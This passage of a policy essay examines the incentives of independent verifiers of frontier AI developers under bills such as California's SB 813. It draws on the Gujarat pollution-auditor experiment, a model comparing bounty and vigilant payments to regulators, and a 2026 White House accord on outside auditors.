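A legislature can also give developers certainty without protecting them from lawsuits, by making verification compulsory. Illinois has done this with its audits, and the FRONTIER Act would do it with IVOs. Developers then know what the law expects, and nobody has to persuade them to take part. Protection from lawsuits is therefore mainly useful to a legislature that lacks the votes for a mandate. California is considering mandatory testing, so it may soon have little use for such protection.

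### A verifier that needs its client

A developer usually chooses and pays its verifier, whether verification is voluntary or compulsory. SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the developer a reasonable market rate, but the payment must not depend on what the IVO finds.

This rules out the crudest arrangement, in which a developer pays only for a pass, but the IVO still has a financial interest in keeping its client. Suppose an IVO charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a developer for ten years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that developer from 10% to 60%, the report costs the IVO an expected $10 million in future fees, even though all its contracts are lawful.

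Weil compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated the bonds. A bank that disliked one agency's view could go to another, so the agencies were under pressure to be lenient. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The fees were only part of the problem, because the agencies also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

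An IVO for frontier AI could be under even more pressure than credit rating agencies were because, like an insurer, it would have only a few possible clients. Investors eventually learned which ratings were wrong when borrowers defaulted, but a lenient IVO might approve dangerous models for years without a disaster exposing it.

A certifier can also gain from being strict if the people who buy the products it certifies care about safety. Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, and Weil accepts that this works, because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might injure. Buyers of frontier AI have less reason to insist on a strict certifier, since much of the harm would fall on other people.

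### Auditors that the factories did not choose

The best evidence on how to fix this problem comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where Duflo and colleagues also tested extra inspections. Gujarat required its most polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

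About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit regardless of a plant's actual emissions. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly only under the new one, so the difference was due to the incentives and not to better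 auditors.

The plants also polluted less once their auditors reported accurately. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those of plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator could already punish heavy polluters, but it could do little while auditors hid their emissions.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show clearly how much each one contributed. SB 813 includes none of them. Its rule on fees covers only the terms of payment, and a developer can still choose its IVO and replace it the following year.

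A government could copy most of the Gujarat system for frontier AI. It could collect a fee from each developer, pay the IVOs itself and assign them by lottery. With only three or four qualified IVOs, an IVO would soon be assigned the same developer again, but it could not win the assignment by being lenient. Each new IVO would need time to learn the developer's systems, and more outsiders would see the developer's secrets. Assigning an IVO for two or three years at a time would reduce both problems.

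Repeating the measurements would be easier for some duties than others. A second team can run the same test on the same saved model. But no instrument can measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. An IVO has to judge that, and two honest teams could disagree. The regulator could therefore punish an IVO more confidently for failing to run a test or inventing a result than for giving a lenient opinion.

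### Paying verifiers to stay alert

In *Both Eyes Open* (2024), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han argue against governments paying verifiers a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. The paper models the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed. In the model, developers and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han compare two ways of paying private regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator except those that the government finds missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

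The two payments lead to different results because some developers behave safely when a thorough regulator is watching but take risks when a careless one is. In a simplified example, either payment is $10 million, thorough work costs a regulator $4 million, careless work costs nothing, and the government discovers every failure. The table shows what each regulator earns, in millions of dollars.

| Developer's behaviour | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant, thorough regulator | Vigilant, careless regulator |
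|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Safe only when a thorough regulator is watching | −4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always safe | −4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Under a bounty, a thorough regulator that deters unsafe behaviour loses $4 million because it catches nobody. Regulators therefore stop paying for thorough work, and developers that adjust to the regulators' behaviour start taking risks. Under the vigilant payment, the thorough regulator earns $6 million for deterring the same developers, and a careless regulator loses its payment.

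The last row shows that a weakness remains when every developer is always safe. A careless regulator then has no unsafe developers to miss and earns more than a thorough one, so standards could slip until some developer took advantage.

The vigilant payment also depends on the government finding failures. If it finds a proportion q of them, a careless regulator watching a developer that adjusts to it expects to keep 10 × (1 − q) million dollars. Thorough work pays better only if 10q exceeds 4, so the government must find more than 40% of failures. Doubling the payment would lower that threshold to 20%. Repeated measurements like those in Gujarat would help the government reach either threshold.

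*Both Eyes Open* presents a theoretical model and does not use data from real regulators, but it gives a good reason to be wary of bounties, which look attractive because they seem to pay for results. SB 813's rule on fees would probably forbid a bounty anyway. A vigilant payment might fit the rule more easily, because it depends on whether an assessment later proves wrong, not on whether the developer passed.

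### Whether government can judge the verifiers

All these remedies need a public body that can recognise a bad verifier, and Weil sees a contradiction in this. Supporters of IVOs want private experts because government doesn't understand frontier AI well enough to judge developers, yet they rely on government to notice when an IVO is too lenient. A government with the expertise to do that would have less need of IVOs.

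He is right that the government would need the same kind of expertise, but it would need less. Suppose IVOs assess five developers twice a year, and each assessment takes ten specialists two months. The ten assessments would take 200 months of specialist work. Repeating two chosen at random would take 40 months, or between three and four full-time specialists for a year. The government could also borrow the expertise, as the Gujarat researchers did from engineering colleges.

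Neither state has yet planned for this. Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection must run the pilot "within available appropriations", so the pilot has no dedicated funding. The same public act also covers the department's work on real estate brokers, plumbing and donation bins. The department must decide whether each applicant's definition of acceptable risk is good enough, and two IVOs could propose very different ones. It can remove an IVO if a serious flaw in the IVO's methods led to a verified model causing the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. The rule is sensible, but the department would learn about the flaw only after the harm had occurred.

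California's agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers would know a great deal, and rivals may be quick to point out each other's weaknesses. But their companies would all benefit from criteria easy to meet. The law's list of reasons for removing an IVO includes conflicts of interest, false statements and doubts about its competence. Unlike the 2025 bill, the list doesn't specifically mention harm caused by a model the IVO had approved.

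### The White House accord

The federal government has so far avoided the question by letting companies choose their own auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for following up the findings.

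The accord is voluntary and only a page long. National Law Review points out that it does not specify who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, how the auditor should test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the freedom to choose an unlicensed auditor as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke its public promise. But a company that hired a lenient auditor would have kept its promise, so the commission would have little to enforce.

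The Cato Institute also asks whether the government would leave a company alone after a good audit. If it did, the accord would become an informal safe harbour, which a company could earn by satisfying unpublished standards applied by an auditor it chose.

Anthropic has already proposed stricter terms in a framework it released in June. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, the framework would require developers of advanced AI to work with evaluators that have no financial interest in them. An evaluator would see the developer's full risk report and its most capable models, then publish a review stating where it disagreed. A developer could still choose a friendly evaluator, but other experts could read the review and criticise it if it was weak. The companies that signed the accord could write these terms into their contracts with outside auditors.
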